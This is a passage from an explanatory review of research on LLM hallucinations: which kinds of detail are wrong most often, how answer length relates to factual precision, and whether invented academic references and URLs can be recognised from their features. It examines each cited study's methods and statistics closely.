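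The two teams also counted errors differently. HalluEntity labels as false only the part of a claim that seems to be wrong, while Qiu and colleagues counted every entity in a false claim as wrong. McAndrew's name appears in five of the claims from her biography, and four of those are false. Qiu and colleagues' method would count her name as wrong 80% of the time, although HalluEntity correctly labels it as true. This difference probably explains why people's names look risky in one study and safe in the other. Numbers have high error rates under both methods, so that finding is more credible than either ranking of names.

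However, Qiu and colleagues counted only named entities, so their results can show that dates are wrong more often than some other names, but not more often than words like "singer". The finished benchmark can't show this either. Its designers chose "numerical deviation" as one of three kinds of error to plant, so the number of false figures in it depends on that choice rather than on how often models get figures wrong.

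### Error rates by type of answer

The answer to a short factual question is a single date, number, person or place, so there is no need to work out which word is wrong. Researchers can use these questions to test whether some kinds of detail are wrong more often than others, but not to compare specific details with vague claims.

Numbers do not consistently have the highest error rate. *FactNet* divided its questions equally among times, quantities, places and relations between entities. On the English questions, GPT-4o gave false answers more often about times and relations than about quantities or places. Dates also did badly in HaluCheck.

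When models do get numbers wrong more often, the questions often require more than recall. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) compared language models with people on Japanese quiz questions. All the models did relatively badly when the answer was a numeral, while people did only slightly worse than usual. But many of these questions required counting, such as how many of the 50 US states have a coastline, and miscounting is a different failure from inventing a statistic.

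*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) examined 800 real exchanges between users and 25 models and found hallucinations in 31.4% of them. The rate was 60% both for conversations about mathematics and numbers and for those about dates, times and calendars. The paper suggests that weak reasoning about time contributes to the rate for the second group. These categories describe what the user asked about, not the words in the answer, so an answer about geography that contains a date falls under neither.

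Counts of errors by type are easier to find than error rates, but they don't show how often each type of word is wrong. *MSQA* (2026), a set of short questions from many languages and cultures, assigns each wrong answer to one main type of error. Wrong dates, counts, percentages and other figures make up 2,862 of the errors, or 6.6%, though some mistakes about dates fall in a separate category for confused historical events and chronology. The most common problem was misidentifying a cultural symbol, often by choosing one better known around the world. The low share for figures doesn't show that they are rarely wrong, because it depends on how many questions asked for one. If 3% of the questions had, 6.6% of the errors would be more than their share, and if 20% had, it would be much less.

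The mix of questions can also have the opposite effect, making dates and names look more error-prone than they are. In SimpleQA, 32.8% of answers are dates and 24.1% are people, so a list of errors would contain many dates even if dates were no harder than anything else. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found that 119 of the questions ask when Colombian municipalities were founded. Any error rate for dates on this benchmark would therefore partly measure how much a model knows about small towns in Colombia. The paper provides a cleaned version of 1,000 questions with a more even mix of answer types, but does not report accuracy for each type.

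Haas and colleagues show how much the error rate for numbers depends on how the answers are graded. For a question about how many people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018, the reference answer is 2,111,578. A model that answered 2,111,532 was wrong under the original rules, which required every significant figure to match. Haas and colleagues replaced this rule with an accepted range for each number. Small counts still have to be exact, but medium-sized numbers may be off by about 1% and very large ones by about 5%.

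With this change, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. The score combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on those the model attempted. Gemini attempted nearly all the questions, so the rise corresponds to about 20 more correct answers. Haas and colleagues classed about 200 questions as numerical, so the looser rule may have reduced the error rate on numbers by around 10 percentage points. That is several times the gap between numbers and common nouns in HalluEntity. What a reader needs the number for also matters. The Edinburgh answer is close enough for almost any purpose, but its exactness suggests more precision than the model had.

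### Real names in the wrong place

Errors look different again when a model summarises a document, because the document supplies most of the names. *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Microsoft built for its products. The researchers collected 500 outputs, mainly from internal summarisation systems, and found hallucinations in 34. Of the errors that readers could check against the source document, only 5% came from an entity that the document didn't mention. With so few hallucinated outputs, that is probably one or two cases, so the exact percentage means little, but most of the errors clearly had other causes. One summary, for instance, dated an event 27 January 2018 by combining a day and a year that belonged to different things in the source.

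Wang and colleagues also tested a detector that flags names, dates and other entities in a summary if they have no match in the source. On 1,400 summaries from an internal benchmark, it caught 39.7% of those with hallucinations, and 49.6% of its flags were correct. They trained another detector to mark any false stretch of text, whether or not it contained a name. That one caught 66.8%, and 61.0% of its flags were correct. On a public collection of summaries, 90.2% of the entity detector's flags were correct, but it missed more than 40% of the summaries with hallucinations.

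This detector flags a name only if the source lacks it, and still misses most bad summaries on the internal benchmark. A rule that flagged every name would catch more of them, but would also flag the many summaries that use names correctly. Wang and colleagues also charted the entity types in hallucinated outputs. As with the counts in *MSQA*, calculating an error rate would require the number of correct entities of each type.

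### Why false vague claims escape notice

All these error rates depend on someone showing that a claim is false, which is easier for some claims than for others. Of the two dates in McAndrew's biography, the exact date of birth is labelled false and "the late 1960s", when she is said to have begun acting, is labelled true. A single line in an encyclopedia can refute a date of birth, but a checker would need a nearly complete record of her career to refute the claim that she appeared in "various" television shows.

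Part of the difference is real, because a vaguer version of a claim is more likely to be true. But checkers are also more likely to miss a false claim if it is vague. This selection effect makes detailed claims a larger share of the errors that people catch than of the errors that models make.

One sample question in the grading instructions for SimpleQA Verified is about how many citations a well-known paper has, and the accepted range is 118,000 to 122,000. The answer "100k" counts as incorrect. The answer "around 100k" counts as not attempted, because the grader treats it as neither confirming nor contradicting the reference. Both answers give the reader the same wrong impression, but only the first counts as an error.

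A calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model writes 500 detailed claims and 500 vague ones, and 10% of each kind are false. A checker catches 90% of the false detailed claims but only 30% of the false vague ones, and accepts everything else.

| | Detailed claims | Vague claims |
|---|---|---|
| Number written | 500 | 500 |
| Actually false | 50 | 50 |
| Share of false claims caught | 90% | 30% |
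| False claims caught | 45 | 15 |
| Apparent error rate | 9% | 3% |

Detail has no effect on truth in this example, yet detailed claims appear to be false three times as often. They account for 45 of the 60 known errors, or 75%, although they account for only half of the real ones. The apparent odds ratio is

$$\frac{45/455}{15/485} \approx 3.2,$$

when the true one is 1.

A checker that is too quick to flag claims as false, like the AI annotator that Obeso and colleagues used, makes this worse. If the checker in the example also wrongly flagged 10% of the 450 true detailed claims and none of the true vague ones, the apparent error rate for detailed claims would rise to 18%, six times the rate for vague claims.

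The effect should be weaker when both kinds of word are easy to check. Whether someone was a singer is about as easy to look up as where they were born, which is another reason to use common nouns as the comparison rather than all the remaining text in HalluEntity. It may also be why the gap between names and other words shrinks so much when names are compared with common nouns. But the common nouns in a biography also include "roles", "work" and "success", which are much harder to refute, so some of the bias against names and numbers probably remains.

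Researchers could correct for the effect by planting errors in both kinds of claim and measuring how many the checker finds. In the example, dividing the 45 detailed errors by 0.9 and the 15 vague ones by 0.3 gives the true number, 50, for both. Obeso and colleagues planted only specific errors, such as wrong dates, misattributed quotes and altered numbers. Testing vague claims the same way would require changes like "won several awards" to "won few awards", and people would first have to agree on when such a statement is false.

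## Do longer, more detailed answers contain a higher share of errors?

When one model writes more about the same subject, the share of false claims tends to rise slightly. In the most careful test, GPT-4o's share of false claims in biographies rose from 5.5% to 9.5% when researchers asked for five times as many words. Across different models, longer answers often have a lower share of errors, because better models tend to write more and make fewer mistakes. Length is also only a rough measure of detail, since a long answer can be mostly padding.

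### How researchers score a long answer

The main methods for measuring factual precision differ in where they look for evidence. FActScore splits an answer into claims and checks each one against a single Wikipedia page, which can lead it to reject true claims. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. FActScore rejected the claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because this fact appears only on the film's own page. Splitting an answer can also produce claims such as "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which can't be checked without knowing which film is meant.

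SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, drops irrelevant claims and runs five Google searches for each of the rest. Zhao and colleagues combined the two approaches in BAFE, which first checks claims against Wikipedia, then rewrites each unsupported claim and runs one Google search for it. If the top five results don't support the claim either, BAFE counts it as false.

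To compare the methods, three annotators with full internet access labelled 786 claims from 18 AI-written biographies. The table shows how often each method matched the annotators' majority vote.

| Method | Agreement with annotators | Cost per answer | Minutes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

The annotators agreed unanimously on only 87% of the claims, so BAFE probably can't do much better on this data. But its labels differ from people's on about one claim in ten, while the effects of length are only a few percentage points. Random mistakes would mostly make a difference between short and long answers harder to detect. A bigger concern is that longer answers probably contain more true facts that are hard to find online, and BAFE would count these as false.

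### GPT-4o at 100 to 500 words

Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They changed only the requested length, from about 100 to about 500 words. In the biographies, the share of correct claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500, with more than half of the drop coming in the first extra 100 words. In the other descriptions, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. The share of false claims rose by more than 60% in both cases.

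They then tested three explanations on the biographies. The first was error propagation, in which one mistake leads to others. They labelled each claim as supported or unsupported and measured how well one claim's label predicted the labels of later ones. The correlation between neighbouring claims was about 0.1 for GPT-4o and 0.18 for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. It was close to zero for claims further apart. Some of the correlation between neighbours may come from single mistakes that the program split into two claims.

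They also changed a fact in the first sentence of each biography (moving Harrison Ford's birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, for example) and had GPT-4o continue from there. Precision dropped from 97.1% to 83.0% in the first sentence, as intended, but only from 92.0% to 91.5% in the second. Across everything after the first sentence, it rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%. This is good evidence that small errors don't cause more errors later on. However, little in a biography depends on the exact date of birth, and a wrong profession in the first sentence might have a larger effect.

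The second explanation was that models become less accurate the more they have already written. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 to 500 words about each person's early or personal life, then 200 words about their career. Precision in the career section stayed close to 92.5% however long the first section was.

The remaining explanation, which the researchers call facts exhaustion, is that a model first gives the facts it can recall most reliably, then less reliable ones if the answer has to continue. To test this, they compared 400 words on one topic with 400 words split between two, and combined the answers so that both conditions covered each topic equally. Splitting raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points for all three pairs of topics. For early life and personal life, it rose from 82.5% to 85.4%. For that pair, if the first half of a 400-word account is as reliable as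 a 200-word account, and both halves contain equally many claims, about 20% of the claims in the second half must be false, compared with about 15% in the first.

So the risk comes from asking for more than the model has learned about a subject, and a long answer about a well-documented subject need not have a much higher share of errors than a short one. This fits Min and colleagues' finding that precision is lower for more obscure people. But the main experiments used only GPT-4o, and Zhao and colleagues inferred from the answers that the model had run out of facts, without examining what it had learned.

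Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, found more evidence of error propagation. They gave 16 small open models prompts that combined five questions on one topic. Accuracy fell from 51% on the first question to 30% on the fifth. It also fell from 45% to 24% after three wrong answers in a row, which they interpret as errors compounding.

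The streaks have a simpler explanation, though. Half of the topics came from rarely viewed Wikipedia pages, and a model that misses three facts about an obscure subject will probably miss the fourth even if the earlier errors have no effect on it. Zhao and colleagues compared each claim with the average for its own biography, which removes differences between subjects and may be why they found such a weak correlation. The later questions may also have been harder in themselves, because an AI model wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles and may have begun with the basic facts. But asking for several facts at once does seem to make small models less accurate, because almost all the models did better when they answered the same questions one at a time, which the difficulty of the questions can't explain.

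### Error rate and error count

The number of false claims rises much faster than their share. Suppose a 100-word biography contains 12 claims and a 500-word one contains 60, with the precision that Zhao and colleagues measured.

| | 12 claims | 60 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Share of claims that are false | 5.5% | 9.5% |
| Expected false claims | 0.7 | 5.7 |
| Expected true claims | 11.3 | 54.3 |

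The longer biography has 1.7 times the error rate of the shorter one but more than eight times as many errors. About half of the five additional errors would have appeared even at the shorter one's error rate, because the longer biography makes more claims. Someone who remembers finding six mistakes in a long answer and none in a short one may therefore greatly overestimate how much less reliable the long answer's individual claims are.

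The longer biography also has 43 more true claims. Whether that is worth five more false ones depends on the reader, and precision ignores the benefit. One alternative, which *FactCorrector* (2026) sets out, combines precision $P$ with a measure of how much the answer covers:

$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{s}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K},$$

where $s$ is the number of supported claims and $K$ is the number a reader is assumed to want. If $K$ is 32, the short biography scores 0.52 and the long one 0.95, although the long one has the higher error rate. *Beyond Precision* (2026) also takes into account how important the missing facts are.

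### Better models can say more and be right more often

When researchers compare different models, the number of claims partly reflects how much each model knows. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, had 14 models write biographies and checked them with FActScore. They report each model's "factual density", the average number of claims per answer. Unlike detail density, this measure does not account for the answer's length or how specific the claims are.

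| Model | Claims per biography | False claims | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36.8 | 4.5 | 12% |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.1 | 3.5 | 13% |
| Llama-2 70B | 24.8 | 8.8 | 36% |
| Llama-2 7B | 13.7 | 7.0 | 51% |
| Alpaca 7B | 9.4 | 5.5 | 59% |
| RedPajama 7B | 28.9 | 20.0 | 69% |

GPT-4 made almost four times as many claims as Alpaca but fewer false ones. Across all 14 models, those that made more claims tended to have a smaller share of false ones (correlation −0.66). The correlation is −0.90 without RedPajama 7B, which made many claims, most of them false. The exact counts may be unreliable because several of the sample answers break off mid-sentence, which suggests that a length limit cut some models' answers short.

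Newer models show a similar pattern. In the data for the GPT-5 release, OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking made 7.2 correct claims per answer and got 4.5% of its claims wrong. The faster gpt-5-main made 5.9 correct claims per answer and got 9.6% wrong.

A newer model can also answer more questions by guessing more. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI compared o3 with its predecessor, o1, on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. Accuracy rose from 47% to 59%, but the hallucination rate rose from 16% to 33%. If both figures are shares of all the questions, as they appear to be, o1 answered 63% and o3 answered 92%. That is an increase of 29 percentage points, 12 from correct answers and 17 from wrong ones.

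### Length as a hallucination detector

Researchers sometimes use answer length as a baseline for hallucination detectors, since a detector that can't beat a word count adds little. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 measures of a model's uncertainty with a simple count of tokens, the fragments in which models write. One test used RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people had marked every passage that the supplied documents didn't support. For Llama-2-13B, token count detected hallucinations better than all 46 measures, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.69 for the next best. Hallucinations appeared in 27% of the shortest fifth of answers and 85% of the longest fifth.

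But this test counts an answer as hallucinated if it contains even one unsupported passage, so the result measures how often answers contain any error, not what share of their content is wrong. If errors were independent and equally common per token, making answers six times as long would raise the chance of at least one error from 27% to 85%. RAGTruth also mixes summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of structured data. If one of these tasks produces both longer answers and more errors, the link between length and errors will partly reflect differences between tasks.

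Within each fifth, length predicted hallucinations barely better than chance, with average AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.57. Length could still matter, because answers within a fifth differ much less in length than answers overall. On another test, Agnimo and colleagues used scoring that would penalize short answers. They counted a long-form answer as an error if its $F_1@32$ was below 0.5, and an answer with ten claims, all true, scores only 0.48.

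*HalluCXR* (2026) tested models that interpret chest X-rays and found that length alone predicted whether a response contained a hallucination with an AUROC of 0.78. In a statistical model that already included length, adding the AI's confidence, question type and case category raised the AUROC only from 0.843 to 0.858. The hallucination rate fell from 59% in the shortest fifth of responses to 35% in the next fifth, but was 97% in the longest. The rate was high in the shortest fifth because many of those responses came from one weak model, BiomedCLIP. A word-count threshold chosen for one model may therefore fail on another.

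Even on short factual questions, longer answers are somewhat more likely to be wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested two small open models on three sets of such questions. The length of a single answer predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.67 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies when a model answers the same question repeatedly, reached 0.77 and 0.73. However, the test counted refusals as hallucinations, and a refusal is often longer than a one-word answer, so the results for length may partly reflect refusals.

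The same paper shows how a grading method can create a link between length and error. Many earlier studies labelled answers with ROUGE, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. Extra text lowers the score even if it is true. When the researchers duplicated sentences in Mistral's answers, the AUROC on one dataset rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although the answers still made the same claims.

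Content-based signals can still be useful among answers of similar length. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), 45% of the shortest quarter of outputs and 70% of the longest quarter were hallucinated. The paper's detector, Latent Critic, still had an AUROC of at least 0.95 within each quarter, so it was detecting much more than length.

Shorter answers are not always safer, either. According to the technology news site DIGIT, telling models to be brief made most of them less reliable in *Phare* (2025), a multilingual benchmark from the Paris testing firm Giskard. It also reported that, in the worst case, the instruction reduced a model's resistance to hallucination by 20%. One likely reason is that a model needs more words to correct a false assumption in a question than to go along with it.

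### Length is not detail density

None of these studies measured the number of names, dates and figures per hundred words, and length can't substitute for that measure. A 100-word answer with 12 such details is four times as dense as a 500-word answer with 15. If a model runs out of facts and starts to pad its answer, density will fall as the answer gets longer.

An example from Zhao and colleagues shows this. GPT-4o's 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru contains four dates in about 110 words. The first 125 or so words of the 200-word version contain only three, along with remarks about his "expertise and dedication". The longer version also wrongly says that Kakru became chief justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009, whereas the shorter one says his term began in February 2010. The false date is in the text with fewer dates per word, and it is less specific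 than the date in the shorter version.

The comparison of one topic with two comes closest to separating detail from length, because both conditions had the same number of words. But it varied how deeply GPT-4o had to go into each topic, not how many specific details it gave. The extra material on a single topic could have been invented names and dates or vague claims about a happy childhood, and either could have lowered precision.

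*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) instead adjusted statistically for answer length. In its experiment, a model answered 50 questions from supplied documents under three instructions: to use one short sentence, to answer from the context (the neutral instruction), or to answer "in detail with supporting facts". Before the adjustment, the short answers were more faithful to the documents than the detailed ones. After it, the order reversed, with the detailed answers scoring 0.82, the neutral ones 0.79 and the short ones 0.71.

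This result is weak evidence that detail makes answers more reliable. The instructions were designed to change length, so few of the short answers are likely to be as long as the detailed ones. Adjusting for length therefore means estimating how faithful a one-sentence answer would be if it were much longer, and the result depends heavily on the formula used. A more direct test would be to request 200 words on the same subject twice, once with few names, dates and figures and once with many, and compare the share of false claims. But asking for many details could force the model to guess, so the test would also need answers to prompts that don't specify how much detail to give.

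## Can invented academic references be recognised from their details?

Invented references can be recognised from their details only to a limited extent. Researchers have found differences between invented and real references, but these vary from model to model. In one of the largest comparisons, references that failed a database check listed fewer authors than the others, and so contained slightly less detail. Invented references are also so rare in published papers that a checker relying on such differences would mostly flag real ones.

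Models often get details wrong when they cite real papers, as Niimi's hand-checked references showed, and web search does not prevent this. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models with web search the titles and author names for 931 real papers and asked for full references. Only 50.9% of the references were correct in every field. Someone who treated any error, such as a wrong year or page number, as a sign of invention would have rejected about half of them, although every paper exists.

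### Links in references from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The best-known early measurement, from April 2023, is Walters and Wilder's *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023). They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write short literature reviews on 42 topics, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge. They then searched databases, library catalogues and publishers' websites for all 636 references. They counted a reference as real if they found a work with the same or nearly the same title and authors. By this standard, GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its 222 references and GPT-4 18% of its 414.

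Most details did not help distinguish real references from invented ones. Only 1% to 2% of references to articles and chapters lacked page numbers, with no meaningful difference between real and invented works. About 98% of the invented articles named a real journal. Formatting mistakes were equally common in both groups. The likelihood ratio for each of these features is therefore close to 1.

Links were an exception, but only for the older model.

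| Model | Invented references with a link | Real references with a link | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 18% | 5% | 3.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8% | 8% | 1.0 |

Knowing that a GPT-3.5 reference included a link raised the probability that it was invented from 55% to about 81%. For GPT-4, the probability stayed at 18%, so distrusting references with links would not have helped readers spot the invented ones.

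These percentages come from small counts. For GPT-3.5, they represent about 22 of 121 invented references and 5 of 101 real ones, and for GPT-4, about 6 of 74 and 27 of 340. If the true ratio were the same for both models, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 20. Following the links didn't reliably show whether a reference was real either, because about a third of the links attached to real works led somewhere else.

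Publication type, by contrast, was a stronger sign of invention in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5. Walters and Wilder found that each model invented 70% of the book chapters it cited. For GPT-3.5, which also invented most of its articles, chapters were about twice as common among invented works as among real ones. For GPT-4, they were about ten times as common, but this ratio is based on only 16 invented chapters and 7 real ones. A chapter reference has more parts than a book reference, since it names both the chapter and the book, but the models may also have seen fewer records of chapters, which databases cover less well than articles.

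The names that models invent can also change between versions. For *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked nine versions of Anthropic's Claude for biographies of fictional experts, using 30 prompts per version. The name "Elena Vasquez" appeared in 66% of answers from Claude Sonnet 4 but only 6% from Sonnet 4.6. A list of suspicious names would need updating with every release, and it would also flag real people with those names.

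The same name was the most frequent author name in 1,655 records that Brzozowski and Chung found on Zenodo, an open repository for research. The records are labelled as articles from two journals that do not exist, and most are dated years before their upload in spring 2026. Their DOIs all work because Zenodo registers one for every upload. A working DOI shows only that someone registered a record, so the journal named in it may not have published the paper.

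### Fewer authors and less "et al."

In a much larger study, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) looked for patterns across many features at once. Naser asked ten models without web search for papers on 101 topics in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, then checked the resulting 69,557 references against three databases. References without a close enough match were classed as hallucinated, and their share ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. "Unverified" is a better word for these references, because the lack of a close match doesn't prove that a reference was invented.

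Naser then trained a classifier to predict which references would fail the check without looking anything up. It used 27 features of the text, including title length, the number of authors, the year and the presence of a DOI. Its AUROC was 0.876. Some of the patterns therefore carry over to new models, since the average AUROC was still 0.834 when Naser trained the classifier on nine models and tested it on the tenth, with a range from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini.

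No single feature performed nearly as well. The best was the year, with an AUROC of 0.619, and the next four all concerned the authors.

| Feature | Unverified references | Verified references |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of authors listed | 1.81 | 2.07 |
| Average length of the author list | 21 characters | 29 characters |
| Contains "et al." | 5% | 22% |
| Average age of the work | 10.5 years | 11.7 years |

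The unverified references name fewer authors, which goes against the usual suspicion of detail. Although "et al." is an abbreviation, it indicates that the paper has more authors, a detail that a model doesn't need to include when it invents a reference.

"Et al." is a stronger reason to trust a reference than its absence is to suspect one. It appeared in 5% of unverified references and 22% of verified ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.23. It was absent from 95% of unverified references and 78% of verified ones, a ratio of 1.2. Overall, 41.7% of the references were unverified. The share would be about 14% among those with "et al." and about 47% among those without it. Flagging every reference without "et al." would also flag 78% of the verified ones.

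### How the scoring affects these results

Some of the difference in author lists comes from the way Naser decided which references were real. Each reference received a score for its similarity to the best match in a database:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times (0.6\,T + 0.2\,A + 0.2\,Y),$$

where $T$ measures how many words the titles share, $A$ how well the authors' surnames match and $Y$ whether the years agree. A reference counted as verified if it scored at least 80.

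Suppose a model cites a real paper with the correct year and a slightly garbled title, so that $T$ is 0.8. The title contributes 48 points and the year 20. If all the authors match, the total is 88 and the reference counts as verified. If none match, perhaps because the parsing program failed to read the names, the total is 68 and the same paper counts as hallucinated. The classifier then learns to predict this label from features of the author list and the year, but the label already depends on both.

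The threshold also placed many real papers in the hallucinated group. Of the references in that group, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79, a range that Naser calls "probable real". An AI model with web search checked 75 references from this range and judged 71 to be real. Counting the whole range as verified reduces the overall unverified share from 41.7% to 17.4%, with individual models between 9.3% and 23.8%. Much of what the classifier learned may therefore be how to distinguish accurate references to real papers from inaccurate ones. Testing whether it recognises invented works would require leaving out the references that scored 65 to 79 or checking them by hand.

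A different definition can favor the opposite result. *Testing Our Foundations (2026)*, an audit of references in computing education research, classes a reference as hallucinated only if it contains verifiably fabricated information. A missing author or venue does not count. This avoids accusing people of fabrication when they were careless. But an invented reference with few details has few that can be proved false, so the references classed as hallucinated may be more detailed than invented references as a whole.

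There is also a problem with Naser's totals. The share of unverified references was 74.1% for requests for recent papers and 55.0% for requests for the most influential ones. A combined share should fall between these figures, but the overall share is 41.7%.

The appendix suggests a possible explanation, because it describes another condition in which Naser gave the models a list of papers and told them to choose five. These answers would lower the overall unverified share if the total includes them and nearly all the listed papers passed the check. With equal numbers of recent and influential papers, 64.6% would be unverified, so about 35% of all the references would have to come from the lists to reduce the share to 41.7%. This is plausible, since the other prompts asked for at least eight papers each. Alternatively, the two higher rates might count each reference once, which would give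 less weight to famous papers that the models cited repeatedly. Naser doesn't say which references each figure includes.

If the lists are the explanation, the range of 11.4% to 56.8% understates how often these models fail when they recall references themselves. The result for "et al." would also need rechecking, because a model could have copied the abbreviation from a list of real papers.

Repeated references could also make the classifier look better. Naser tested it on all 69,557 references, in which the same well-known papers appear many times. Copies of one paper could end up in both the training and the test data, and its title length and author names would make it easy to recognise. Testing on an unseen model doesn't remove this problem, because different models cite many of the same papers. The features may also help the classifier by revealing a paper's field. The share of unverified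 references was almost twice as high in structural engineering as in AI, probably because models have learned less of that literature.

### References that come up again

Repetition across answers was a much stronger sign of whether a reference was real than anything in its text. Naser gave each model the same prompt three times. References that appeared in only one of the three answers passed the database check 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those that appeared in two or three. The odds of being real were therefore about 20 times as high for repeated references. The corresponding odds ratio for "et al." was about 5.

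Agreement between models gave a similar result.

| Number of models that cited the title | Share that passed the database check |
|---|---|
| One | 16.5% |
| Two | 87.4% |
| Three or more | 95.6% |

This makes sense if models recall real papers from the same literature but make up false ones at random. Many plausible titles are possible, so two models seldom invent the same one. In a similar test that Kalai and colleagues used on short questions, a model abstains if its two answers differ.

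The lists of papers may have inflated these results as well. When ten models choose from the same list of real papers, they are bound to agree on many of them, and those papers will pass the check. That would be weak evidence about agreement between models that have to recall references from memory. Small errors could widen the gap further. If one model garbles the title of a real paper, the garbled version counts as a separate title that only one model cited, and it is less likely to match the database.

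Models from the same company agree more often, so their answers are not independent evidence. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared 54% of their combined titles, while most pairs of models shared between 15% and 25%. Models in the same family may agree because they were trained on the same data, including any mistakes in it. A reference that only one model gives can still be real, especially if the paper is obscure. Keeping only the references that several models agree on would favor papers that are already famous.

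### Web addresses and the number of citations

Many chatbots now search the web and cite pages instead of recalling papers from memory, but this doesn't eliminate invented references. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the web addresses that ten systems gave in answer to 100 research questions. They counted an address as invented if it did not work and the Wayback Machine, a large web archive, had no copy of the page. Between 3% and 13% of addresses met this definition. Between 5% and 18% did not work, including addresses of pages that had once existed.

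Because the archive is incomplete, a real address counts as invented if its page disappeared before the archive saved it. But Rao and colleagues did not count addresses whose sites blocked their program, so they would have missed any invented ones on those sites. They expect the true rates to be higher than their estimates.

They also asked whether systems that cite more are less reliable per citation, which is close to asking whether detail predicts fabrication. They conclude that, if anything, more citations go with lower reliability. The table gives each system's average number of addresses per question, based on their totals.

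| System | Addresses per question | Share invented |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.0 | 7.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.4 | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o Search | 3.9 | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o mini Search | 4.0 | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.4 | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.1 | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17.4 | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3 | 4.6% |
| OpenAI deep research | 41.2 | 3.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 113.1 | 13.3% |

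The evidence that systems which cite more also invent a larger share comes largely from the last row. Deep research agents run many searches and write long reports. Google's agent cited by far the most addresses and invented the largest share of them. But OpenAI's agent cited more than any of the ordinary chatbots and invented only 3.5%, a smaller share than all but two of the chatbots. Across the ten systems, the rank correlation between the number of addresses cited and the share invented is −0.2. Without Google's agent it is −0.65, so among the other nine, systems that cited more tended to invent a smaller share.

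Rao and colleagues also report that the two deep research agents together invented 10.7% of the addresses they gave, compared with 4.8% for the other eight systems. Google's agent supplied almost three quarters of the two agents' addresses, so the 10.7% mostly reflects that one product.

A second test used questions written by experts in 32 fields. GPT-5.1 gave 46.4 addresses per question, of which 8.5% did not work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fewer (28.3) but had a slightly higher failure rate, 9.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 10.7 and had the lowest failure rate, 4.2%. With three systems in this test and ten in the other, differences in how each company built its search could easily outweigh any effect of the number of addresses. Every dead link from the four OpenAI chatbots with the fewest citations pointed to a page that had never existed, which suggests that these chatbots wrote some addresses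 from memory instead of copying them from search results.

Readers could not tell which answers to distrust even from a strong correlation across systems. Google's agent might invent 13% of its addresses in both short and long reports. It might also invent more when it finds few sources, which would make its answers with fewer links less reliable. Researchers could find out by comparing one system's answers to questions of similar difficulty. Rao and colleagues instead built a tool that lets models check and replace their own links.

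### How rare invented references are in published papers

The references discussed so far came straight from a model. Invented references are far rarer in published papers, because most references in a typical paper don't come from a chatbot, and people who write papers with AI may delete or correct invented ones.

The broadest estimate comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The researchers searched for each title in two large databases, then searched Google Scholar for those they hadn't found. The share they couldn't find was stable until late 2022, shortly before AI writing tools became common, and then rose. Because typing errors and gaps in the databases can also make real references impossible to find, they count only the rise above the earlier level as invented.

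By August 2025, the estimated share of invented references was as follows:

| Collection | Main subjects | Invented references |
|---|---|---|
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% |
| PubMed Central | Medicine | 0.27% |
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 0.39% |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% |

These collections gained an estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trends continued to the end of the year. The estimate is statistical, so it doesn't identify which references were invented. It also leaves out references that attach a real title to the wrong authors or journal.

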